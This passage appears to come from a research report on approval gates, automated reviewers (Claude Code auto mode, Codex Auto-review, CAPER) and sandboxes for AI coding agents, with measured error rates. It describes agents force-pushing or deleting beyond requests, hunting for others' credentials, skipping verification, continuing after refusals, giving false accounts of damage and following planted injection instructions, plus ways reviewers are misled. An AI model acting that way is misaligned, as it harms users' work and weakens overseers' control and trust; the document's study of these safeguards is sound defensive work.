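| Whether anyone can undo it | 14 saved changes exist in no other branch |
| How it relates to the request | You asked to "clean up old branches" and didn't mention the server |
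| What approval covers | This command, once |

The harness could get most of this from Git and the user's messages. Anthropic already gives some comparable facts to its automated reviewer, a classifier. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier receives the current state of the repository, and before a push it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. A person deciding whether to approve the same action would benefit from the same facts.

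Salerno and colleagues emphasize whether the user can undo an action. Deleting a file that Git can restore is very different from deleting the only copy, though both prompts might show the same `rm` command. They suggest that a prompt should show how to undo the action, if it can be undone, and that irreversible actions should require a stronger warning or an additional confirmation. This would also make serious prompts look different from routine ones.

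Scripts are more difficult because the harness can't generally predict what one will do. It could show changes to the script since the user last approved it, or hold its file changes for review, as YoloFS does. Holding changes doesn't work for an email or a payment, which leaves the machine at once. When the harness can't predict what a script will do, the prompt should show that its effects are unknown instead of presenting the command as routine.

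The source of the description also matters. An agent that has misunderstood the task will repeat the misunderstanding when it describes its action, and one controlled by a prompt injection may describe the action however the attacker likes. The approval prompt should therefore take its facts from the harness where possible and label the agent's explanation as the agent's own.

Having another model translate technical actions into plain language introduces new mistakes. Yan built a translator that labels each of an agent's tools by its consequences, such as spending or deleting. In a test where a simulated user had banned one kind of action, the translator failed to stop 14% of the tools of that kind. A prompt that wrongly described a deletion as an edit would be worse than one that just showed the command.

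In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because they are short of time, tired or faced with too much of it. People would soon skip or skim an approval prompt with five paragraphs of context too. The important facts should be short and come first, with the full command underneath for anyone who wants it.

Nobody has yet shown that better prompts of this kind lead to better decisions about coding agents. Wu and colleagues list it as a hypothesis for future work and ask whether previewing an action's effects would improve decisions or only make people more confident. Yan's participants had clear descriptions and still approved two in five of the unrequested actions. Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted commands even though the danger was supposed to be clear. Better prompts can help people who read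 them, but they can't do much for someone who has stopped reading after dozens of prompts that day.

The answers a prompt offers also matter. One practitioner described to Salerno and colleagues refusing several of Codex's requests during a debugging session. After a while Codex stopped asking and carried on, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. A plain "no" doesn't show whether the user objects to this command or to the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues propose separate answers for the two, so that a user could forbid either reading one password file or doing anything that requires the password.

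## Automated reviewers in place of a person

When a model answers approval requests, d depends on what the model can read about the action, how strict its instructions are and what it infers the user has authorised, rather than on whether somebody is tired or in a hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI have described how their reviewers work and published some error rates, and academic researchers have tested two quite different designs.

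### How auto mode decides

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, dates the launch of Claude Code's auto mode to 24 March 2026. As Anthropic describes it, a proposed action goes through up to four steps:

1. The harness applies the user's deny, ask and allow rules. If one matches, that usually settles the matter.
2. If no rule matches, the harness lets reads and most edits inside the project run. Anthropic exempts these edits because the developer can review them later in version control.
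3. The harness sends everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The classifier answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block if in doubt. If it clears the action, the action runs.
4. If the classifier flags the action, it reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. This second verdict is final.

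The two stages save time and money because most actions pass the quick check. Only the last instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the first one's computation. *Auto Mode*, a documentation page for the coding agent Qwen Code, describes a similar two-stage reviewer.

Claude Code can run in Code Mode, where the agent writes a program that makes several tool calls. According to Anthropic, the classifier reviews the program once before it runs and doesn't review the calls inside it.

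An agent can give part of its task to a second agent, called a subagent. The agent's instruction then takes the place of the user's message, so anything in it would look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the delegated task before the subagent starts, then each of the subagent's actions, and finally its report. If the classifier finds a problem in the report, the main agent still gets the report, with a warning attached.

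After a block, the agent receives a reason. In most sessions, this is only the rule's name, such as "Data Exfiltration". The user can open a list of recent blocks and approve an action for another try. After repeated blocks, the harness returns to prompting the user, who can't change how many blocks this takes. Approving the action in the prompt switches auto mode back on. If the classifier fails to return a usable verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

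### What the classifier reads

At launch, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations, the descriptions it attaches to its tool calls and the output of its tools.

The agent's explanations could mislead the classifier. An agent trying to finish a task might write that a deletion is safe because the user approved something similar earlier, or that a branch is definitely its own. If the classifier can't see these explanations, it has to judge the deletion itself.

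Planted instructions usually enter a session through tool output. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation", and the agent tries to do so. The classifier never receives the file, but it can detect that the command sends passwords to a strange address and that the user never asked for this. A separate check scans tool output before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent.

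Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs to the classifier. When the input included the agent's messages and the tool output, the classifier did worse on a set of overeager actions. When the input included only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

Removing the output also removes evidence the classifier could use to check the agent's actions. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, the agent had picked the job with the most similar name. Anthropic says auto mode would block that action because the job might have belonged to someone else.

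A related problem is that when the agent runs a script that was already in the repository, the classifier may have little more than the script's name to go on. Anthropic tells the classifier to judge what a command really does, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. It can do this because the tool call that wrote the script contains its contents.

### How often auto mode gets it wrong

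A reviewer can make two kinds of error. Its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Anthropic measured both in March 2026:

| Test set | Size | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
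| Real overeager actions | 52 | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents most needless blocks by releasing about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage flagged, but it also releases about 11% of the overeager ones. Well over half of the missed overeager actions are therefore ones that the first stage had flagged.

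The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday work but also the least precise. It amounts to about 9 of the 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The first-stage figure of 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or it was flagged later. The set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for the classifier to catch. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to choose what the classifier reads, and a classifier usually does better on examples used to tune it than on new ones.

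The false-positive rate also depends on what the 10,000 calls contained. Auto mode blocked about 40 of them, or 0.4%. Anthropic doesn't say how many were reads and project edits, which would have skipped the classifier. If the classifier reviewed only 2,000 of the calls, it blocked about 2% of those.

Even a low false-positive rate can mean that most blocks are mistakes. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. Auto mode would block about 8 of them, along with 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be needless. Anthropic argues that a needless block only forces a retry, because the agent usually finds another way. But a user who reviews the blocked actions would mostly find harmless ones, and might get used to approving them, just as people get used to approving prompts.

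These rates describe an older version of auto mode, whose classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March. Anthropic says that by November the default was Claude Sonnet 5, the list of blocked actions had grown well beyond the original twenty or so rules, and Anthropic's servers were reviewing actions for many sessions. In Anthropic's later study with 1,053 testers, auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands, but those commands were clearly dangerous, and the 52 real ones may have been subtler.

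### When a vague request passes for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

For example, a user might tell the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes that a developer offers for others to review and merge). The agent decides to tidy the PR's history with a force push, which overwrites the branch on the server and can erase a colleague's work. A force push is one way to do what the user asked, but the request doesn't mention overwriting anything, and many users would have expected a few edits to the text.

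Similarly, the classifier mistook the user's approval of one action for permission to take comparable actions later in the session.

Many of these mistakes probably happen in the second stage. To clear a harmless action that the first stage flagged, the classifier often has to check whether the user asked for it. That check can also turn up a sentence that sounds like permission but doesn't cover the action. This would explain why more reasoning led to more misses. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

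Removing the user's messages would prevent this kind of error, but the classifier would then block actions the user had requested, as it did when it received only tool calls.

The current rules are stricter about what counts as consent. As of November, Anthropic says that to clear a block, a user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough, but naming the branch as well may be. The approval covers a single action unless the user makes it a standing one. The 17% figure predates this documentation, so it doesn't show how well the classifier applies the stricter standard.

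Users can also state limits in the conversation, such as "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying". The classifier then blocks matching actions until the user lifts the limit, and the agent can't lift it by deciding the condition has been met. But the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation, so the limit may be lost if the harness has compacted that part of the session. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

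### Codex Auto-review

Codex sends fewer actions to its reviewer, a separate Codex agent, because the sandbox handles most actions. This reviewer reads more than Claude Code's classifier does. According to OpenAI, it receives a compact transcript that typically includes the user's messages, the updates the main agent showed the user, and relevant tool calls and their output. It doesn't receive the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does.

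Tool output shows the reviewer where a job number came from or what a file contains. But the reviewer also reads the agent's account of what it is doing and any instructions an attacker has planted in a web page. Anthropic found that such material made its classifier worse. That result may not apply to OpenAI's reviewer, which uses a different model and policy.

In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the agent stopped to ask the user 3 times. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. That is 240 times as many interruptions, consistent with the "roughly 200x" Trębacz and colleagues report.

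In tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests to leave the sandbox that OpenAI staff had approved in March 2026. This figure measures agreement with staff who may have been approving by reflex, so some of the requests it refused may have deserved refusal. The reviewer also refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, including unintended data transfers and irreversible operations.

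This figure isn't comparable with auto mode's 17%, although it looks better, because OpenAI's examples were synthetic and Anthropic's were real. Trębacz and colleagues also don't say how many examples they used. The reviewer in their tests ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. They found that more capable models were better at spotting risk and at working out what the user wanted.

After a refusal, Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reason and tells it not to seek the same result by a workaround. The agent must find a safer alternative or ask the user. Codex ends the agent's turn after 3 refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block. Claude Code gives the user more authority, because once it has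 gone back to asking the user for approval, that approval is enough.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that people and automated tests found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and that they don't expect systems of this type ever to give firm guarantees. They concede that the reviewer can't guard against a model that hides its intent, and recommend monitoring the model's reasoning as a separate defence. Anthropic's classifier is designed to ignore the agent's reasoning, so it too needs other monitoring to catch a model whose actions all look innocent.

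### How settings change the reviewer's verdict

The user's settings still affect which commands an automated reviewer checks. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest allow rules, but commands that match a narrow rule still skip the classifier. Anthropic warns that such a command may include a destructive option the user didn't think of when saving the rule. The `classifyAllShell` setting suspends every allow rule for shell commands while auto mode is on, but it makes commands slower.

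OpenAI leaves more of this to the user. It advises against broad rules, such as a rule for `python`, because they often "erase the very boundary Auto-review is meant to guard". If too many harmless requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI suggests adding a specific folder to the sandbox or a precise rule for one test command before loosening the reviewer's policy.

The classifier also needs information about which locations belong to the user. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, listed missing context about the user's environment as one reason a risky action might get through. Missing context can also cause needless blocks. By default, the classifier treats only the working folder and the Git remotes configured for it at the start of the session as trusted. It would block an upload to a company's own cloud storage until someone lists that storage as trusted.

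Users and administrators describe their environment in ordinary sentences under the `autoMode.environment` setting. They can name the company's internal websites, cloud storage and production servers, and the places where it keeps customer data. Adding such an entry changes the reviewer's verdict on the same upload command. This trust covers only sending data, so listing a storage account doesn't give the agent permission to delete it.

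The classifier also has soft and hard block rules. A user can clear a soft block by specifically describing the action, but a hard block stays in place whatever the user says. Anthropic's hard blocks include sending data to untrusted places. Users can add their own rules, but they can easily remove protection by accident. A custom list of soft blocks that omits the entry `$defaults` replaces all the built-in ones, including those against force pushes and production deployments.

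A developer can override an organisation's soft blocks by adding a personal exception, so an administrator who wants a firm limit has to use a hard block or a deny rule in managed settings.

After several blocks, Claude Code may offer to draft the description of the environment from the project's files and the commands in recent sessions. The user accepts or discards the whole draft and can edit individual entries afterwards. A user who accepts the draft without reading it may be trusting a destination that the agent used once by mistake.

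### A push to a private or public repository

Suppose a user asks the agent to "commit this and push". The commit contains an internal product plan that the agent copied from another, private project. The command is `git push origin main`, and auto mode normally allows pushes to the repository the agent is working in. At launch, the built-in rules blocked pushes straight to the main branch, but Anthropic has since relaxed that rule.

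Whether the push is harmless depends on who can read the repository, and the command doesn't show that. Anthropic's documentation from October and November implies these outcomes, though a model applies the rules and could decide differently in a particular case:

| Situation | Likely outcome in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Nothing suggests that the repository is public | The classifier assumes it is private and allows the push |
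| The user mentioned earlier that the repository is public | The classifier blocks the push, because the plan comes from a private project |
| The agent ran a command that reported "public", but the user never mentioned it | The classifier may allow the push, because it doesn't see the command's output |
| The repository is private, but the commit also contains a password | The classifier blocks the push |
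| The agent pointed `origin` at a new address during the session | The classifier blocks the push, because it doesn't trust the new address |
| The user has an allow rule for `git push *` | The push usually runs without review |
| The user has an ask rule for `git push *` | The user gets a prompt |

The third row is the most worrying, because the agent has detected that the repository is public and the reviewer hasn't. In August, Anthropic announced that the classifier checks whether a push's destination is public, private or trusted. The October documentation qualifies this, stating that the evidence has to be something the classifier can read, such as the user's own message. Anthropic describes this limit for reviews that Claude Code requests itself, so it may not apply where the company's servers do the reviewing.

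A user can prevent the mistake by telling Claude Code that the repository is public, in the conversation or in the description of the environment. If the user wants to publish the plan, giving permission may not be enough, because the classifier could treat the push as a leak and apply a hard block. The user would then have to run the command themselves or leave auto mode.

### CAPER: judging what a command did

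The classifier and the Codex reviewer both try to predict what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPER, a system for shell commands that runs each command first and then decides whether to keep the result.

CAPER saves a snapshot of the agent's container, disconnects the container from the network and runs the agent's command there while recording what it does. It condenses the record into a short report that lists changed files, attempted connections to other machines, any password files the command read and anything it printed. A model compares the report with the user's request. If it approves, the changes stay and the agent gets the output. If it refuses, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

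A command's text isn't enough to determine its effect. For example, `make clean` might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, and CAPER's report would show which.

Wu, Chen and colleagues used two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 tasks in which doing what the user asked in the obvious way causes harm, such as leaking a password. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each YoloFS-Ext task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

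| Reviewer | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER in the researchers' harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The second and third rows make the fairest comparison, because both used Claude Code with the same agent and the same reviewing model. But the reviewing model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, so the results are better evidence about the design of auto mode than about the version Anthropic's customers use. The researchers also built the hidden-harm tasks to contain harm that a reviewer of text can't see, so the smaller gap on SABER (14.8% versus 10.0%) is probably a better guide to ordinary work.

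Further tests on the hidden-harm tasks showed why observation helped. When the reviewing model read the full conversation but had no report, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When a model predicted the command's effects from the command and the files it referred to, harm fell to 3.9%, but 61.8% of the safe twins were still blocked. With the observed effects, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm and only 1.0% of the safe twins were blocked. A suspicious reviewer can prevent a lot of harm without any evidence, but only by also refusing much of the legitimate work.

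The reviewer did even better with the report and the command but without the conversation. Only 1.0% of the dangerous tasks then ended in harm, and it blocked no safe twins. The conversation may have given the model reasons to excuse the damage, much as auto mode can treat a vague request as consent. But nobody in these tasks had asked for the hidden deletion, and in real work a reviewer without the request couldn't tell a deletion the user wanted from an accident.

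The timing of a review matters as well as the evidence. YoloFS, the filesystem described earlier that holds an agent's changes, showed the agent a summary after each command and left it to undo any damage. Under this setup, 35.3% of the hidden-harm tasks ended in harm. The agent never undid anything in 36 runs, and 33 of those ended badly.

CAPER can't try and then undo actions that take effect outside its container, such as pushing code, deleting a branch on a server or sending an email. Because the container has no network, CAPER could only block the push in the previous example and report the attempted connection. A malicious program might also detect the test and behave well, or wait until later to do harm. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who adapted to CAPER.

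The added delay was small in these tests. Reviewing a command took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and running the command in the sandbox added roughly half a second if the reviewer approved. But the tighter review reduced the share of SABER tasks that agents finished safely, from 57.4% when nothing checked them to 48.6%.

### Predicting what the user would say

A reviewer could also try to learn each person's preferences. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues built an assistant that predicts whether a user would let an agent share a piece of personal data with a tool, such as a date of birth with a travel service.

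The researchers recruited 205 people online and showed each a series of imaginary requests. Participants could answer "always share", "never share", or yes or no for that occasion only. The assistant gives a language model the person's earlier answers, some facts about the person, and predictions based on people who answered similarly. The researchers tested the assistant on 7,563 "always" and "never" answers from 181 participants.

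It predicted 85.1% of them correctly. Restricting it to high-confidence predictions raised its accuracy to 94.4% but covered only 25.9% of the requests, so the user would have had to decide the rest.

With no earlier answers from the person, its accuracy was 66.9%. Always predicting "share" would have been slightly more accurate, at 69.3%. With the person's answers about one to four earlier requests, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

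In 15.2% of the cases where the person had chosen "never share", the assistant predicted that they would share. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish this error from an unnecessary refusal, but wrongly sharing a password or a passport number could do much more harm.

Even an assistant that perfectly predicted a user's answers might not make good decisions. None of the participants shared exactly the necessary data every time. When they wrongly believed that a tool needed some piece of data, they shared it in about 78% of cases. An assistant trained on these answers would learn to share too much. Salerno and colleagues raised this objection to treating past approvals as evidence of what a user wants.

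Predicting a user's preferences seems better suited to personal data than to shell commands. People differ in what they are willing to share, and 69.7% of pairs who saw the same requests agreed on at least 60% of the data types. But a developer who has approved fifty pushes hasn't expressed a preference about the next push, which may contain a password.

### Who gains from an automated reviewer

The case for automated review rests mostly on how people respond to approval prompts. In Anthropic's study, auto mode caught far more of the planted commands than the testers did, even late in a session. A model can review later commands as carefully as the first.

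The classifier can also catch mistakes in an otherwise sensible plan. Anthropic describes two sessions in which it blocked Claude's action. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

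How much a user gains from an automated reviewer depends on how they handled approvals before. Someone in bypass mode had no reviewer, so even one that misses 17% of overeager actions is a large improvement. Someone who read every prompt carefully may lose protection, and Anthropic calls the change "arguably a regression" for such users.

Suppose a careful developer would refuse 95 of every 100 overeager actions. If auto mode refuses 83, 17 get through instead of 5. But the developer can refuse only the actions they are asked to approve. If they have an allow rule for Python and 30 of the 100 actions are Python scripts, they see the other 70 and refuse about 67. Auto mode ignores that rule and reviews all 100, so it would still refuse about 83. The developer would do better than auto mode if they deleted the rule and reviewed all 100 themselves, provided they could tolerate the extra prompts.

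According to Anthropic, auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although Claude still asks when the user's request explicitly depends on it. Anthropic had counted such questions as a form of oversight in its study of agent autonomy. If Claude asked which branches to delete, for example, the classifier would not have to guess which ones the user meant.

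A developer can review some commands personally and leave the rest to a classifier in the same session. With an ask rule for production deployments, the harness brings those commands to the developer even in auto mode, while routine ones go to the classifier. The developer sees few prompts and can more easily recognise the important ones. If the agent writes a deployment command in a form the rule doesn't match, the command goes to the classifier instead.

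## What the surrounding system permits around the gate

An agent does much of its work without requesting approval, because a sandbox, a stored password or an open network connection already permits it. These conditions also determine how much damage an approved action can do.

### How a sandbox and a gate divide the work

A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can do without approval, and the gate handles requests to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that in Codex, the programs an agent runs, such as Git, package managers and test runners, have the same limits as its other commands. Commands that stay within those limits run without review, even if the user has turned on the automated reviewer.

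The sandbox also restricts a Python script while it runs, which makes up for the gate's inability to predict what the script will do.

Anthropic says Claude Code's optional sandbox for shell commands has two modes. In one, sandboxed commands generally run without prompts. In the other, the usual prompts still appear, and the sandbox adds a second limit. By default, sandboxed commands can write to the working directory, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added.

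The expected harm has two parts:

expected harm = a × H₁ + b × (1 − s) × H₂

Here a is the number of harmful actions that stay inside the sandbox, and H₁ is their average harm per action. Similarly, b is the number of harmful actions that need to cross the sandbox boundary, H₂ is their average harm per action, and s is the share of them that the gate stops.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent does ten harmful things a year inside its sandbox, each taking an hour to repair, and attempts one outside it that would take 500 hours to repair. If the gate stops 80% of such attempts, the expected repair time is 10 + 100 = 110 hours a year. With no sandbox and no gate, it is 10 + 500 = 510 hours.

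If the user shrinks the sandbox so that five of the ten small accidents also need approval, and the reviewer still stops 80% of the harmful requests, the loss falls only to 106 hours. But a smaller sandbox also means many more prompts for harmless work. If the reviewer gets tired and stops only 60% of the harmful requests, the loss rises to 207 hours.

### Sandboxes that are too tight or too loose

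Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports and found 41 in which a sandbox was too tight or too loose for the work. They count both problems under one label, so the figure doesn't show which is more common.

Sandboxes that were too strict have blocked test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors. Some users turn the sandbox off altogether after repeated offers to rerun failed commands without it.

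Even one offer to run a blocked command outside the sandbox can defeat the sandbox. In a test of eleven ordinary-looking commands with hidden destructive effects, Codex's sandbox blocked every command at first, but Codex then asked whether to run it outside the sandbox to complete the task. The prompt showed the command but not the damage it would do, so Zhong and colleagues didn't count these cases as successes.

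Sandboxes that were too loose let agents delete project files and leak credentials readable from inside the sandbox. No approval prompt appears for these actions, because the sandbox already permits them.

People usually loosen a tight sandbox with a small exception, such as one extra folder, but they can easily make the exception too large. The configuration that OpenAI published for its own staff adds the whole `~/development` folder. People who work on several projects then see fewer prompts, but an agent fixing one project could change every other project in that folder without asking.

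Users should also check that the sandbox is running. On Linux, Codex warns at startup if the program it uses for sandboxing is missing, and Anthropic doesn't support its shell sandbox on native Windows.

### Credentials the agent inherits

A sandbox on a laptop doesn't limit what a password or access token can do on another machine. Agents often work with the user's own logins, so if the user can delete a production database, the agent probably can too. The gate receives the command and perhaps the name of a server, but generally not the token's permissions. Depending on those permissions, the same deployment command could affect one test system or a company's entire account.

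Agents also look for credentials that nobody gave them. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent got an authentication error during a task and searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. Anthropic says auto mode would block this search because the tokens might belong to a different task. A gate that lets all reads through would not flag the search, and if the agent later used one of the tokens, that command might look like an ordinary login.

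Checks on the server can also be weaker than they look. In another of Anthropic's examples, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with an option that skips verification. If the engineer's login permits that option, the server's check can't stop the agent from deploying.

The most useful change is to give the agent a credential with fewer rights. Other measures protect the credential without limiting what it can do. At OpenAI, for example, Codex keeps its own login details in the operating system's password store rather than in a plain file. PegasusAI Studio, designed by Thareja and colleagues, creates a new scheduler token for the user at the start of each session so that agents never hold a shared administrative account. The studio's public deployment also removes bearer tokens, a common kind of access key, from text before it reaches a model.

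Ordinary repairs can also spread credentials. Studio's scheduler starts each job without the keys from the user's session, so a job that needs one fails. The documented fix is to copy the key into the job's environment. An agent that applies this fix also gives the key to every machine that runs the job. A reviewer who sees only a request to repair a failed run may not notice this.

### The Kiro outage

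In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was involved in a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times report, which cites four people familiar with the matter, that engineers let Kiro make some changes and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, a Reuters story, gives the same account and adds that the Financial Times reported at least two outages involving Amazon's AI tools.

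Amazon blames user error in configuring a role (a set of access rights). It says the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. It calls the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. According to Engadget, Amazon also said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before any action, but that the employee had "broader permissions than expected".

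The two sides disagree more about the cause than about the events. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence but did not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment. It is unclear from either account whether Kiro showed an approval prompt. The engineer may have approved the deletion, or the settings may have allowed it without approval, so the case can't establish whether the gate or its reviewer failed.

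The outage shows why access rights matter. With a narrower role, the deletion would presumably have failed whatever the gate did. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the outage by hand. But a person might not have chosen to delete the environment, so the agent's decision may have been a cause as well as the misconfigured role.

Amazon has since added mandatory peer review for production access. If AWS itself enforces the review, a second person has to approve the access even when the user has turned off Kiro's prompts.

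### Network access

Because Codex's network access is off by default, an upload or download from a sandboxed command has to go through the gate.

Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. Without network limits, an agent under an attacker's control could send out the user's SSH keys, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

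Claude Code's sandbox prompts the user when a command needs to reach a new domain. In auto mode, the agent instead lists the domains alongside the command, and the classifier reviews them together. This gives the reviewer more context, because the domain alone shows where data might go but not what the command would send there.

A domain can also serve more than one purpose. If a user approves a code-hosting site so that the agent can download a package, the same approval may let a later command publish private code there. A list of allowed domains can't allow downloads from a site while blocking uploads to it. The list works better when the sandbox also prevents the agent from reading anything the user wouldn't want published.

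### Runs with nobody to answer

During an unattended run, the gate may correctly identify a dangerous action when nobody is there to approve or reject it. A refusal can leave the task half finished, and if this happens every night, the person responsible may be tempted to switch the job to bypass mode.

Anthropic warns that its shell sandbox isn't enough protection for a fully unattended run, because it restricts only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in editing tools, for example, work outside it. A container or virtual machine restricts the whole agent, and users can run the shell sandbox inside it for additional protection. The container should have only the credentials and network access the job needs, since nobody will be there to stop the agent from misusing them.

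An action can also start work that continues after the review. In one PegasusAI Studio case, an agent diagnosed a failed image reconstruction, rebuilt the missing software packages with the user's approval and submitted the workflow again. That submission started 55 jobs, which ran for eight and a half minutes. A person who approves a submission approves all its jobs at once.

Studio requires approval before every submission by default, so an agent can't submit a workflow while the user is away. Studio also runs some checks that don't need a person. For example, before submitting a workflow, it compares the configuration with the computers that will run it, and blocks the submission if the workflow needs a shared filesystem that isn't there. Fixed checks like this work well for unattended runs, but someone has to know in advance what to check for.

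### Tasks passed to a subagent

When an agent delegates work to a subagent, the reviewer can mistake the agent's instructions for the user's. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a sign-up test fails. The agent decides that old accounts are causing the problem and tells a subagent to delete them from a shared test database. A reviewer that sees only the subagent's conversation would conclude that the user asked for the deletion.

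In auto mode, Anthropic's classifier first checks the task when the main agent delegates it. At that point, the classifier can still see that the user asked only for an explanation, and it can refuse the delegation.

If the first check misses a problem, later checks are less likely to catch it. Suppose each check alone would catch 83% of overeager actions. Two independent checks would together miss only about 3%. But after the first check misses a deletion, the second reads an instruction that appears to authorise it. In the worst case, the second check would catch nothing that the first missed, and the two together would still miss 17%.

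A limit the user stated in the conversation, such as "don't change the shared database", could get lost in the same way if the main agent doesn't repeat it. A deny or ask rule avoids this because, according to Anthropic, subagents go through the same steps as the main agent, including the user's rules.

The final check covers cases where a subagent starts with a harmless task and then reads a web page with planted instructions. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did and attaches a warning if something looks wrong. The warning may keep the main agent from relying on a corrupted report, but it comes too late to prevent an upload that the subagent has already made.

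### Undoing changes instead of asking first

If the user can easily reverse an action, the harness doesn't have to require approval first. It can let the agent work and then show the user the results.

Recovery is often difficult. Of the publicly reported cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how recovery went, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. Where the reports described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%.

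Git solves only part of this problem. It doesn't track files outside the repository, or files the user has told it to ignore, which often include large or sensitive ones. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent could delete.

Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS works at a lower level:

1. The harness runs each of the agent's commands inside YoloFS, where the files look and behave normally.
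2. When a command changes a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS only marks it as absent. The original stays where it was.
3. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can go back to an earlier snapshot.
4. At the end, the user reviews the combined changes and either commits them to the real files, discards them or leaves them for later. The agent can't commit its own changes.

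When an agent goes back to a snapshot, YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned changes, so the user can still see what went wrong. The agent can also return to them if going back was a mistake.

An agent can't unread a secret, so YoloFS keeps an approval gate for sensitive files. For each folder, users can allow access, deny it, make files read-only, or have YoloFS ask before any access or only before writes. If a build script tries to read an SSH key under an "ask" rule, YoloFS pauses the script and shows the user the file and the program requesting it. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

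The user's answer can also become a rule for that file or folder, regardless of which command accesses it next. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, Codex instead offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. Accepting would have approved later `sed -i` edits to any file.

### Whether agents notice the damage

The eleven commands with hidden effects were part of a test of YoloFS. Each task asked for something routine, such as running a linter (a program that checks code for errors) or cleaning up old build files, but the command also deleted or overwrote files it shouldn't have touched. Some were short scripts the agent could read, and others were compiled programs with no source code.

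Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in ten of the eleven tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and restored the previous snapshot in eight, though Zhong and colleagues hadn't told it to look for destructive changes. In one task, it saw that a linter had deleted two files, judged this unusual and undid the command.

In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes but accepted them. A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent took for normal behaviour. An installer overwrote two configuration files, and a repair tool reset two others. These changes seemed to fit the task.

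Zhong and colleagues say that YoloFS prevented harm to the real files in all eleven tasks, because the changes were still waiting for the user's approval. But they didn't test whether people would reject those last three sets of changes. YoloFS makes users more likely to catch harmful changes by showing the actual effects and asking once at the end, but a tired user might still commit them without reading the list.

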